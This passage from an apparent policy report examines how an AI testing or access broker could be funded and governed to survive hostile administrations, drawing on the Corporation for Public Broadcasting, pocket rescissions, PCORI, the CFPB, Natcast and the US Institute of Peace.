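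The institute's freedom to publish is just as insecure. On 30 November, at Burnham's request, it published a letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Another prime minister could tell the institute to keep such a letter private, much as the American administration stopped its testers from publishing in June. If the institute were a separate corporation like ARIA, it could publish without asking permission, unless a minister issued a national security direction to prevent it.

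## Public broadcasting and the withdrawal of money voted in advance

ARIA's Act protects the agency's legal existence but leaves its income to ministers. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that Congress created in 1967 to pass federal money to American radio and television stations, was also promised an income. For nearly 50 years Congress voted the corporation's money two years before the year it could be spent, a practice called advance appropriation. In July 2025 Congress cancelled two years of that money in a single law, and eight days later the corporation announced it would close.

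### Why Congress voted the money early

The Carnegie Commission, whose 1967 report led to the corporation's founding, wanted to keep the corporation's funding out of the annual budget. It proposed a tax on sales of television sets, which would have provided a steady income. Congress created the corporation but funded it through ordinary appropriations instead of the tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025).

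In 1975 President Gerald Ford's administration proposed committing five years of money at once. According to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the appropriations committees disliked putting the money in an authorization bill but did not object to committing it early. The two sides compromised on two years in advance, so Congress settled the corporation's budget for fiscal 2023, for example, while writing the rest of the budget for fiscal 2021.

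Supporters expected this gap to separate funding from reactions to particular programmes. If a documentary had angered a senator in 2021, the next sum open to an ordinary vote would have been the one for 2023, and the programme would no longer have been news by the time a cut took effect. A House committee wrote in 1975 that advance funding would reduce both the risk and "the appearance of undue interference".

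The corporation also had practical reasons to want its money voted in advance. A major series can take several years to make, and stations could use the federal commitment to persuade universities, states and donors to contribute. An AI access broker would benefit in similar ways, for example when hiring evaluators or renting secure premises for longer than a year.

### The rescission of 2025

On 3 June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion, most of it foreign aid. The request included all of the corporation's money for fiscal 2026 and 2027, about $1.07 billion according to USAFacts' *What's in the Rescissions Act of 2025?* In May he had issued an executive order against funding news outlets he considered unfair or partisan. The White House had also tried to dismiss the corporation's Democratic board members and to stop it from funding PBS and NPR, the best-known national suppliers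 of public television and radio programmes.

Trump used a procedure in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Richard Nixon refused to spend money it had appropriated. Trump's request, which the Act calls a "special message", started a 45-day period in which he could withhold the funds. If Congress doesn't rescind the money by the end of that period, the president must release it.

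The Act also makes a rescission easier to pass than most laws. The Senate normally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a bill, but the Act limits debate on a rescission bill that follows a special message, so a simple majority is enough. One party can therefore cancel money that it needed the other party's votes to appropriate.

The House passed the bill on 12 June. The Senate removed a cut to HIV/AIDS programmes and approved the rest by 51 votes to 48 early on 17 July. The House accepted the change by 216 to 213 the next day, the last of the 45 days allowed for Congress to act, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2025). Trump signed Congress' *Rescissions Act of 2025* (2025) on 24 July, 51 days after his request. No president had used the procedure successfully since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

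The bill would have failed if two members of either chamber had switched sides. With margins that narrow, advance voting helped the corporation because its opponents had to win a vote in both chambers to take the money away, whereas under annual funding its supporters would have had to win votes to provide it.

The same Congress had approved the $535 million for 2027 only four months earlier, in March 2025. That money was also the easiest kind to cancel. For some other bodies, such as the African Development Foundation, Congress took money only from "unobligated balances", meaning sums the agency had not yet committed. The corporation had no committed sums to protect, since even its 2026 money would not become available until 1 October 2025.

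The corporation had less than ten weeks between Trump's signature and its first missed payment. On 1 August it said it would cease operations in January 2026, citing the rescission and a decision by Senate appropriators to leave it out of their bill for 2026. The corporation had always depended on appropriations. Its main grants had supplied 10.6% of public television's revenue and 6.0% of public radio's in fiscal 2024, so many stations could carry on without them, although some local ones relied on federal money far more heavily.

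Anger about one programme can fade during a two-year gap, but many Republicans had objected to PBS and NPR for years, and waiting was unlikely to change their minds. A broker could face either kind of opposition. If it published an embarrassing report about a well-connected company's model, the anger might fade before the next open budget, but a governing party that thought the state should not test AI models at all would still think so two years later.

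### Pocket rescissions

Trump needed Congress's approval to cancel the broadcasting money. At the end of August 2025 he tried to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid without it. He sent Congress a special message about the money, which would expire on 30 September, and withheld it in the meantime. In this method, called a pocket rescission, the president makes the request so late that the funds lapse before the 45 days Congress has to consider it are over. If Congress does nothing, an ordinary request fails but a pocket rescission succeeds. No president had done this for nearly 50 years (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

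The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considers the manoeuvre illegal. It reasons that the 1974 Act permits a temporary delay but requires the president to release the money unless Congress cancels it. Agencies can't commit funds that have expired, so the president must release them while there is still time to commit them. The White House replies that the Act does not expressly forbid late requests. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* sided with the president in 2025, stressing that the withholding was temporary while Congress considered the request. The withholding is temporary for the first few weeks, but its effect becomes permanent once the deadline passes.

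Humanitarian groups sued over the foreign aid, and a district court ordered the government to release it. The administration then argued in the Supreme Court that the Act left such disputes to Congress and the president, so private groups could not sue. In September 2025 the Court let about $4 billion lapse while the case continued. It thought the administration had made "a sufficient showing" that the Act barred the groups' suit and gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs, but added that its order was not a final ruling.

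On 25 September 2026, Trump again withheld money Congress had approved, this time mostly for domestic programs. He withheld about $810 million from 11 accounts, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the November elections. Refugee resettlement accounted for $567 million of it (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Trump’s $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). Four days later, GAO told congressional leaders in a letter titled *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president "may not force the expiration of budget authority" that Congress had enacted. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, called GAO "hyper partisan" (Roll Call, *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says*, 2026).

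States, housing groups and an association of education grantees sued within days. In the housing case, the administration had withheld $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress provided for housing advice, which about 175 organizations had expected to share, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). On the last evening of the fiscal year, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline so that the plaintiffs would not permanently lose the money while she considered whether the cancellation was lawful (Hood-Nuño (2026), in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). A broker in the same position would need lawyers ready to file within about four days.

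No court had upheld a pocket rescission on its merits by 7 October 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, which strongly criticizes the practice. But the president can withhold money without winning on the merits if courts decide that the people who lost it cannot sue. An appeals court ruled in August 2025 that it was for GAO to bring lawsuits over withheld funding (Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025)).

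GAO had not sued by October 2026. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, said this was because GAO had only an acting head, who was wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. Her remarks appear in fedbudgetguy's Substack log of budget disputes. According to the same log, the White House had suggested Vought's deputy for the permanent post. In 2025, Republicans in Congress had advanced a bill to cut GAO's budget by about $500 million and bar it from bringing these cases. GAO, the main enforcer of the 1974 Act, thus has some of the same weaknesses as an AI broker, with an insecure budget and no permanent head.

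Congress could change the Act, but the Senate rejected a permanent ban on pocket rescissions in January 2026.

### Money the government has already committed

Recipients with signed awards have a stronger case than those still waiting for one, although NSF's cancelled grants show that signed awards can still lose their funding. In October 2026 GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* found that the EPA had broken the 1974 Act by pausing and then terminating $1.5 billion of environmental grants it had already awarded. Congress later rescinded the programme's uncommitted money.

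Several courts have also ruled for recipients, often under laws other than the 1974 Act. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the government from ending billions of dollars in grants merely because its priorities had changed (Gillies (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). In August a divided appeals court in Washington upheld an order against freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, reversing a ruling by three of its own judges (Law360, *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*). In September two district courts ruled that the government had unlawfully ended a $7 billion solar programme. One relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions (Biren (2026), in *Two Courts, One Conclusion*).

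These victories came late. The environmental grantees waited more than a year and a half for GAO's finding, which did not restore their money. In August 2025, the Supreme Court also let the government cut nearly $800 million in medical research grants while lawsuits over the cuts continued. The grant rule that Congress has put on hold would probably make such cases harder for recipients to win.

A government can also hold up money by dismissing the staff who award it. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (October 2026) concerns a health research agency that dismissed its grant staff and then awarded fewer grants. GAO found that withholding the grant money was illegal. But according to Government Executive (2025), GAO had held in 2025 that an agency may cut staff to save money as long as it does not simply keep the savings. The agency may spend them on anything its lump-sum appropriation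 permits, so a broker without its own line in the appropriations law could lose its money without anyone breaking the 1974 Act.

### A broker with $10 million a year

Suppose such a broker is an office in a federal department. Congress gives it $10 million a year, votes the money two years ahead, and allows it one fiscal year to commit each sum. A hostile president takes office on 20 January 2029, nearly four months into fiscal 2029. If Congress has passed that year's budget on time, it has voted the broker $10 million each for 2029, 2030 and 2031. If the budget is late, as it often is, Congress has not yet voted the 2031 money. Of the 2029 money, the broker has paid out $3 million, signed grants and contracts for another $4 million, and not yet committed the remaining $3 million.

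| Sum | Position on 20 January 2029 | What the president can do alone | What Congress can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | Paid out | Very little, unless someone misspent it | Very little |
| $4 million | Obligated but unpaid | Stop payments or end the awards, and risk losing in court | A rescission, though it usually takes uncommitted money |
| $3 million | Unobligated | Delay it until it expires on 30 September | Cancel it by simple majorities |
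| $20 million | Voted for 2030 and 2031 but not yet available | Nothing yet; from each 1 October, delay that year's money | Cancel it by simple majorities |

The money already paid is the safest. The $4 million is worth defending in court but risky to treat as cash, since the Commerce Department recovered money already committed to Natcast, a semiconductor research nonprofit. The remaining $23 million depends on who controls Congress.

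If the president's party has reliable majorities in both chambers and moves as fast as Congress did in 2025, it could cancel that $23 million by 12 March. The broker could perhaps keep operating for some months on the contracts it has already signed. It would have been in much the same position under ordinary annual funding, so voting the money two years ahead would not have given it more time.

If one chamber refuses to pass a rescission bill, the broker would have money in law until 30 September 2031, about 32 months after the inauguration instead of about eight. Those two extra years could carry it past the midterm elections of November 2030 and into a new Congress. During that time the president could still release the money slowly and send Congress a special message each September, because a chamber that can block a rescission bill can't make the budget office release the money.

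Congress could close part of that gap by copying the way it paid the broadcasting corporation, which was due to receive all $535 million of its 2026 money in early October. If the broker were a separate corporation and the law required the Treasury to pay it in full on 1 October, it would have all its 2029 money in its own account by inauguration day. There would then be nothing left to withhold through a pocket rescission the following September. The president might refuse to make the next October's payment, but the 45 days would normally run out by about mid-November, leaving more than ten months for a lawsuit before the money expired.

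Congress could instead let the money remain available until the broker spends it. With no deadline, a late request could not cause the money to expire. But unspent balances would build up over the years, and a hostile majority could cancel them all at once.

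## The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute and mandatory funding

Congress funded the broadcasting corporation in advance but still had to vote on the money every year. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder of studies that compare medical treatments, does not need a yearly vote because a standing law provides for payments into its account until September 2029. Congress provided for the institute in the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health law. Republicans spent much of 2017 trying to repeal that act, but in 2019 Trump signed a law renewing PCORI's funding for ten years.

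The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress also created in 2010, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote by Congress. But its director has to request the money, and in 2025 the acting director refused to request it.

### A board that the president doesn't appoint

The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains PCORI's founding law, describes the institute as a nonprofit corporation that is "neither an agency nor establishment" of the government. PCORI hires its own staff and signs its own contracts, so layoffs in a federal department do not include its employees. The proposed rule that would make federal grants easier to end covers grants from agencies, so it probably wouldn't apply to PCORI's awards.

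The board has 21 to 23 members. Two are federal officials: the directors of the National Institutes of Health and of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a small research agency in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The comptroller general, who heads GAO, appoints all the others and chooses the chair. The appointed members serve staggered six-year terms. The board hires the executive director.

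The members of the National Science Board also had staggered six-year terms, and the White House dismissed them by e-mail. PCORI's law doesn't restrict dismissal either, but a president would have a much weaker claim to dismiss board members appointed by the comptroller general, an official of Congress. The president nominates the comptroller general, subject to the Senate's consent, but the term is 15 years, so most presidents inherit a predecessor's choice.

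The post was still vacant in October 2026, however, so Trump may get to fill it. If about seven of PCORI's seats come up every two years, a comptroller general loyal to the president could fill 14 of them in four years. Together with the two federal officials, those appointees would hold 16 of the 23 votes. The law slows such a takeover by reserving seats for particular groups, including patients, doctors, insurers and drug companies, but a determined comptroller general could find sympathetic people in each.

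Congress can use this method of appointment only for some institutions. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the comptroller general, whom Congress can remove, could not carry out executive duties under a budget law. A broker that funds research and publishes results could probably have a board chosen this way. If the broker could also order developers to hand over models, this method of choosing its board would be open to serious constitutional challenge.

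PCORI must also make research findings public within 90 days of receiving them. The American testing office had no such duty when the administration stopped its reports in June 2026. PCORI's findings must not include treatment guidelines or recommendations about insurance coverage, payment or policy. That restriction and the reserved seats probably made the institute easier for insurers and drug companies to accept. The seats also give industries a say in research on their own products, which would be awkward to copy in a body that deals with AI developers.

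### How money enters and leaves the fund

PCORI's money passes through a federal trust fund, whose rules are in the U.S. Code section *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*. The first of the fund's two main sources of income is the Treasury's general fund, which pays in an amount set by law for each year. That amount is $338 million in fiscal 2025 and $355.5 million in 2026, and it rises to $399 million in 2029. The payments for 2020 through 2029 total about $3.3 billion.

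The second source is a fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own workers. The Treasury collects the fee and credits the fund with that amount, minus the income tax revenue it loses because of the fee. PCORI never has to collect money from companies or negotiate with them. Transfers from the trust funds of Medicare (federal health insurance for older people) were a third source until 2019, when Congress replaced them with larger payments from the general fund, according to PIPC's *Friends of PCORI Reauthorization Coalition Commends Congress for Extending Funding*.

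The Treasury must move the money into the trust fund at least monthly, using estimates that it corrects later. It invests any money the fund doesn't immediately need in US government debt and adds the interest to the fund.

PCORI's funding is mandatory because the institute can use its share of the trust fund "without further appropriation". PCORI gets 80% of the fund and HHS gets 20%, most of which the department must pass on to AHRQ. In fiscal 2019, the fund received an estimated $703 million, of which PCORI got $563 million, AHRQ $112 million and the health secretary's office $28 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*. The same report puts PCORI's share in 2012 at $120 million.

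PCORI's trust fund is less secure than its name suggests. Someone who sets up a private trust gives the money away, and the beneficiary can sue a trustee who misuses it. With a federal trust fund, the government provides the money, holds it and writes the rules. PCORI's trustee is the Treasury secretary, a presidential appointee. The fund's balance records what the law currently allows the institute to spend, and Congress can change that law. Congress created a trust fund for recreational trails in 1991 and repealed it in 1998, and PCORI's fund now occupies the same section of the tax code.

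The law makes it harder to divert the money quietly. If the Treasury spends any of it on a purpose the section doesn't permit, all further payments into the fund must stop, even if a later law outside the tax code approved the spending. This discourages other parts of Congress from diverting the money, but if they did so anyway, PCORI would lose its income.

The law forbids PCORI to accept gifts or earn revenue from other activities, so it can't protect itself by raising its own money or building an endowment.

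### The renewal in 2019

The original law let PCORI spend from the fund until 30 September 2019. Three days before that date, Congress extended the deadline to 21 November. On 21 November a second law extended it to 20 December, and on 20 December a third extended it to 30 September 2029. The first two laws gave PCORI more time to spend the money already in the fund but added no new income for 2020. All three extensions were attached to government spending laws, so for three months PCORI depended on the annual budget negotiations it was designed to stay out of.

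PCORI had support in both parties. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy and Shelley Moore Capito, both Republicans, sponsored a Senate bill to renew it, Ripon Advance reported. Even so, the renewal nearly ran out of time twice.

Congress also used the occasion to enlarge the institute's board, allow more seats for insurers and employers, add maternal mortality and developmental disabilities to the research priorities, and tell PCORI to consider the costs of treatments where appropriate. These changes were mild, but a Congress that disliked the institute could have demanded much more, because PCORI's supporters needed the bill to pass.

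PCORI's funding expires in September 2029. Until then, opponents have to pass a law to cut it off. After that, it continues only if Congress passes a renewal, which either chamber can block by doing nothing and the president can veto.

The total risk may still be lower than under annual funding. Suppose that each annual vote carried a 5% chance of a crippling cut. The chance of at least one such cut over ten years would be about 40%, so a single renewal with a 20% chance of failure would be less risky. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But an annual cut usually leaves an institution with some money, and the next Congress can restore the rest. If PCORI's renewal fails, the fund closes and any remaining balance goes back to the Treasury, so the institute could not use money saved in the account to keep operating until Congress renewed its funding.

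The fund also expires at a bad time, about eight months after the next president takes office in January 2029. That president will have a strong bargaining position without having to propose any cut. Research suffers before then too, because a study that starts in 2027 could easily run past the deadline. Congress could have reduced the danger by requiring a decision two years before the money stopped, or by letting the payments continue at the old level until it voted otherwise.

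### PCORI and its neighbour in 2025 and 2026

PCORI kept operating through the first two years of Trump's second term. GAO reported in March 2026 that the institute's auditor had given its 2025 accounts a clean opinion. *Patients for Patient Safety US Awarded Funding for Project* (Nahum, 2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 PCORI had approved $300,000 for a project on missed, wrong and delayed diagnoses. The general fund's payment for 2026 was worth about $284 million to PCORI, not including its share of the insurance fees.

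AHRQ fared much worse. It supports similar research, but it is part of HHS and gets most of its money from annual appropriations. Congress gave it $345 million for fiscal 2026. By late July, it had spent less than $15 million on grants and had not issued a new one for over a year, according to *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026). Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026) reports that AHRQ also ended dozens of existing grants that month, many of them already delayed indefinitely.

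The comparison favours PCORI's design, but it's hard to say which feature mattered most, because PCORI differs from the other body in having its own income, its own staff and a board that the president didn't choose. It may also have attracted less hostility. If anyone in the administration did try to cut or control PCORI, they didn't stop it from making awards, but two quiet years are weaker evidence than surviving a serious attack would be.

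AHRQ also receives part of the trust fund, with the same legal guarantee as PCORI's share. But the law guarantees only that the money reaches the department, where officials still have to award it.

### The director who would not ask

On paper, the CFPB's funding was in some ways safer than PCORI's. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that each quarter the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that sum, up to an annual ceiling that rises with public-sector pay. The funding has no expiry date, the appropriations committees may not review the transfers, and unspent money stays available. Congress also exempted the bureau from apportionment by OMB, which it did not do in PCORI's trust fund law.

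Opponents argued that funding without a yearly vote was unconstitutional. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the standing law was itself a valid appropriation. Congress can therefore fund an institution such as a broker permanently.

The bureau's funding was vulnerable because its director could choose not to request any. In early 2018, during Trump's first term, acting director Mick Mulvaney requested nothing for one quarter and used the bureau's reserves instead. In 2025, Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, and made Vought acting director while he remained head of OMB. Vought announced in February that he would request no more money that fiscal year because the reserves, which should have protected the bureau in a bad year, were "excessive", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025).

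In November 2025 the Justice Department gave a stronger reason. By law, the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The department argued that earnings meant profits, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022. On that reading, the bureau could not lawfully draw any money. The bureau told a court that it expected to run out of operating funds in early 2026 (Cooley's *Judge Rules CFPB's Refusal to Request Funding Violates Preliminary Injunction*).

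The bureau's employees' union was already suing to keep it open. On 30 December, the judge in that case, Amy Berman Jackson, ordered the administration to keep requesting money. Banking Dive reported that she noted the process had worked "seamlessly" since 2011, including during the years of losses. Ten days later, Vought asked for $145 million and said he disagreed with the judge.

In March 2026 a California judge, Edward Davila, ruled for two community groups and called the refusal a "transparent attempt" to shut the bureau down (Bloomberg Law's *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules* (2026)). Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) reports that he found the director must work out what the bureau needs and request it, and has no authority to decide what counts as the Federal Reserve's earnings. He read "earnings" as revenue because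 Congress normally writes "net earnings" when it means profits. He also reasoned that if the word meant profits, the bureau's income would depend on the Federal Reserve's balance sheet, which was the kind of uncertainty Congress had tried to avoid.

The government had a respectable argument about the law's wording. In *New York v. Vought* (2026), which a group of states brought in Oregon, the government's lawyers said the law contains no "specific unequivocal command to request funds". The law plainly orders the Federal Reserve to pay but is less direct about whether the director must request the money. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) adds that counting all revenue as earnings creates a constitutional problem of its own. In September 2026 the Oregon court held that the refusal to request funds was unlawful and violated the separation of powers, according to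 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026). Three district judges have now rejected the administration's position.

### What the court orders achieved

The table gives the bureau's requests by quarter, in millions of dollars.

| Period | Requested | Acting under |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 (two quarters) | 494 | Chopra |
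| April to December 2025 (three quarters) | 0 | Vought |
| January to March 2026 | 145 | Vought, after a court order |
| April to June 2026 | 75.8 | Vought, after a court order |
| July to September 2026 | 51.7 | Vought, after a court order |

The judges could make Vought request money, but the law let him decide how much. His requests for fiscal 2026 totaled $272.5 million, about 58% of the ceiling for that year and 37% of what the bureau had received in 2024. In July he requested $51.7 million, which the Federal Reserve paid within three days. He wrote that he was asking only to comply with Jackson's injunction, and that the bureau could do its job on a "significantly smaller budget" (Vought (2026), in *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*).

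A judge could in theory rule that a request was too small, but that would mean deciding how many examiners and lawyers a regulator needs, which judges are usually reluctant to do. The plaintiffs were also outsiders. An agency would normally be the first to complain about missing money, but here the head of the agency was withholding it.

The bureau's staff faced layoffs at the same time. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked an attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of them. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* described the result more narrowly, saying the court had sent a plan to lay off about half of the remaining workforce to the district judge for review first.

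In July 2025 Congress lowered the ceiling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the original 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for later changes in pay, to 6.5%. This cut the maximum for that year from $823 million to about $446 million. Congress made the change in a budget reconciliation law, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Congress could probably use the same procedure to cut PCORI's payments, so a standing law gives less protection than it seems to when one party controls both chambers and the presidency.

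Other bills would go further in both directions. Two would set the CFPB's funding ceiling at zero, and another would abolish the bureau. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee support a bill that would restore the old funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Trump could veto it even if the next Congress passed it.

### Writing automatic payment into a broker's law

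If Congress wanted to fund an AI access broker this way, the statute's exact wording would matter a great deal. PCORI's law specifies the sums and requires the Treasury to transfer them, so no one has to certify that the money is needed. If the law instead let the broker's director request "up to $10 million a year", a hostile director could request nothing, or only $2 million after a court intervened.

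The sum should probably rise by a formula. PCORI's fixed payments needed a new schedule in 2019, whereas the CFPB's ceiling rose automatically for more than a decade. The formula has to be simple, though. The CFPB's was tied to the Federal Reserve's "earnings", which caused no trouble until the Federal Reserve began to lose money and a government wanted to use the ambiguity of that word.

Congress could pay for the broker with a fee on large AI developers, which the Treasury would collect as it does PCORI's insurance fee. The broker would not have to ask the companies it deals with for money, and a company that disliked a report could not retaliate by withholding payment. The companies could still lobby Congress to repeal the fee, and would have a good opportunity whenever it came up for renewal.

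A director who didn't want to test models could still leave the broker's money unspent. Congress could make that less likely by having a board like PCORI's hire the director and requiring the broker to commit most of each year's money by a fixed date.

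## Natcast and the US Institute of Peace

PCORI's separate legal existence may help explain why it did so much better than AHRQ in 2025 and 2026, but in 2025 the Trump administration broke up two other nonprofit corporations that depended on federal money. Natcast, which ran the national semiconductor research centre, lost an agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. The US Institute of Peace, a research and training body, lost its board, its president, its headquarters and nearly all its staff.

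The president had no power to appoint or dismiss Natcast's trustees, but Congress had never authorized anyone to create Natcast. Congress created the US Institute of Peace by statute, but the president appointed most of its board.

### How the Commerce Department set up Natcast

The CHIPS Act, a law to revive American chipmaking, required the commerce secretary to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center and run it as a consortium of public and private bodies. The act did not mention a new corporation. In April 2023 the Commerce Department announced that an independent nonprofit would operate the centre, although no suitable nonprofit existed yet.

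The Commerce Department then did most of the work of creating Natcast, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). The department picked a five-member committee, which chose the trustees, and gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook containing a ready-to-file certificate of incorporation, draft bylaws and more than a dozen internal policies. One trustee, a senior adviser to the commerce secretary, had helped choose the committee that selected her. The trustees incorporated Natcast in Delaware in October 2023, largely following the department's drafts.

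On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, Natcast signed a ten-year agreement with NIST. The Commerce Department announced an award of up to $6.3 billion to run the centre. The commonly cited figure of $7.4 billion probably includes a chip-packaging facility that the agreement also covered.

The terms were unusually protective. NIST had to pay in advance, annually and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. The government gave up its usual right to terminate for convenience and could end the agreement only for specified reasons and under specified procedures. On paper, the contract was much stronger than the one for the NAIRR Operations Center, whose funding depends on NSF's priorities.

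### Why the department called the agreement void

In August 2025 Lutnick (2025) told Natcast's chief executive that the agreement had never had legal force. If so, its restrictions on termination were also void, and he didn't have to satisfy them.

His argument relied on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if another law specifically authorizes it. Congress passed the act after finding that agencies were using corporations to do government business, which put large sums beyond congressional oversight.

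The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, published its reasoning a week later. It found that the CHIPS Act did not specifically authorize the creation of a nonprofit. It considered both the act's mention of a consortium and the secretary's broad power to make agreements too general. It also reasoned that Congress knew how to authorize a nonprofit, because it had expressly ordered the creation of one for energy research elsewhere in the same legislation.

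The office concluded that the department had "established" Natcast, even though private citizens had signed the incorporation papers. It considered the founders' links to the department, the help they received, and the department's part in drafting the founding documents.

The office decided whether Natcast acted as an agency by looking at who created it, what it was for, who funded it and how much the government controlled it. The government's case was weakest on control, because the department could approve some projects and review annual financial plans but didn't appoint the board. The office thought the other factors outweighed this. It added that a lack of control could even count against a corporation, because Congress in 1945 had worried about unmonitored spending.

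This reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect a broker by having an agency set it up as a nonprofit. A corporation that the agency controls looks like part of the agency, but if the agency gives up control, a court might find that it has unconstitutionally handed public power to a private body. The office mentioned this risk but did not examine it.

The government's case was respectable. In 1998 GAO's lawyers had also said that an agency could not get around the 1945 act by telling someone else to create the corporation. But the Office of Legal Counsel had earlier advised the department informally that Natcast was lawful, while warning that the question was close, and it withdrew that advice under the new administration. Its opinion is not a court ruling, and the office is part of the executive branch, which was trying to get out of the contract.

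Lutnick also complained that the agreement tried to bind future administrations. It did, and his objection is fair, because an outgoing government was promising billions of dollars over ten years to a corporation that Congress never approved. Congress could have removed the main legal argument against Natcast with one sentence in the CHIPS Act authorizing the secretary to create a nonprofit operator.

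### What happened to the money

Lutnick announced that he was "clawing back" $7.4 billion from Natcast, as Zhang (2025) reported. But Natcast had drawn only $50 million, less than 1% of the total, so the government was mostly refusing to make future payments. Even if a government promises to pay each year's funding in advance, it still holds the money for later years.

The agreement was due to support Natcast until 2034, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* (2025). Natcast shut down within months. Lutnick had warned that Natcast would do any further work at its own risk, and reserved the right to take legal action against it. By November 2025 the department planned to distribute billions of dollars from the centre's budget itself, through a single call for proposals.

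Natcast apparently never won a court ruling or a settlement. It would have struggled to pay for a long lawsuit, since the government supplied virtually all its income. It could have argued that it had relied on the department's assurances, but the Office of Legal Counsel gave that argument little weight because Natcast's leaders had helped create the arrangement and presumably knew the risks.

### An institute with its own law

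Unlike Natcast, the US Institute of Peace was created by Congress itself. A 1984 law established it as an "independent nonprofit corporation" to study and teach ways of resolving international conflicts without violence. The law gave it the powers of an ordinary District of Columbia nonprofit, except the power to dissolve itself. It could ask Congress for money directly, and OMB could only comment on the request.

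The US Institute of Peace's board had 15 voting members. The US president appointed 12 outside experts with the Senate's consent, and the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University held the other three seats automatically. No more than eight voting members could belong to one party, and the law restricted the US president's power to remove the outside members.

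The institute also had a headquarters in Washington, which stood on federal land that the institute managed. The building cost $169 million, of which private donors gave $70 million. An endowment held another $15 million in donations and $10 million in unspent appropriations. These figures come from Judge Beryl Howell's opinion in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, as published by FindLaw.

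### The takeover of March 2025

On 19 February 2025 Trump declared the institute unnecessary in an executive order and directed it to shrink to the minimum the law required. On 14 March he dismissed the appointed board members without following the statute's procedures. The three remaining members, all government officials, replaced the institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson, an official of the US foreign aid agency.

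Three days later, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency entered the headquarters with law enforcement officers from three agencies. The new leaders transferred the building free of charge to the General Services Administration, which manages government property, and dismissed nearly all the staff. By mid-May the headquarters had four or five employees and the institute had stopped all its programmes, according to lawyers for its ousted leaders.

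The takeover, from executive order to occupied building, took 26 days. Board members and the institute sued the next day, but Howell refused to issue an emergency order, partly because the ousted leaders could speak for the institute only if their dismissals were unlawful. A broker could face the same difficulty, since the people who control a corporation normally decide whether it sues. The broker's founding law could help by letting dismissed board members sue on its behalf until a court decides whether they still hold office.

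### What the courts have decided

Howell ruled for the institute on 19 May 2025. She decided that it was part of the federal government but not the executive branch. In her view it was a think tank that served both Congress and the executive, and research, teaching and publishing did not amount to executive power. Congress could therefore restrict the dismissal of its board. She added that any executive power the institute did use was too small to make the restrictions invalid. Because the dismissals were unlawful, the new leaders had no authority, and she declared the layoffs and the transfer of the building void.

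The ruling stayed in force for 39 days. On 27 June three judges of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it because they thought the government would probably win its appeal. They found that the institute exercised substantial executive power. It shaped foreign affairs through "soft power", including grants and fellowships for people abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025). The judges reasoned that a president who could not control this work would find it harder to pursue his own foreign policy. They did not think that being a nonprofit corporation put the institute outside the government.

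Howell and the appeals judges described much the same activities. A fellowship for a foreign scholar, for example, can be classed as education because of what the scholar does or as diplomacy because of why Congress funds it.

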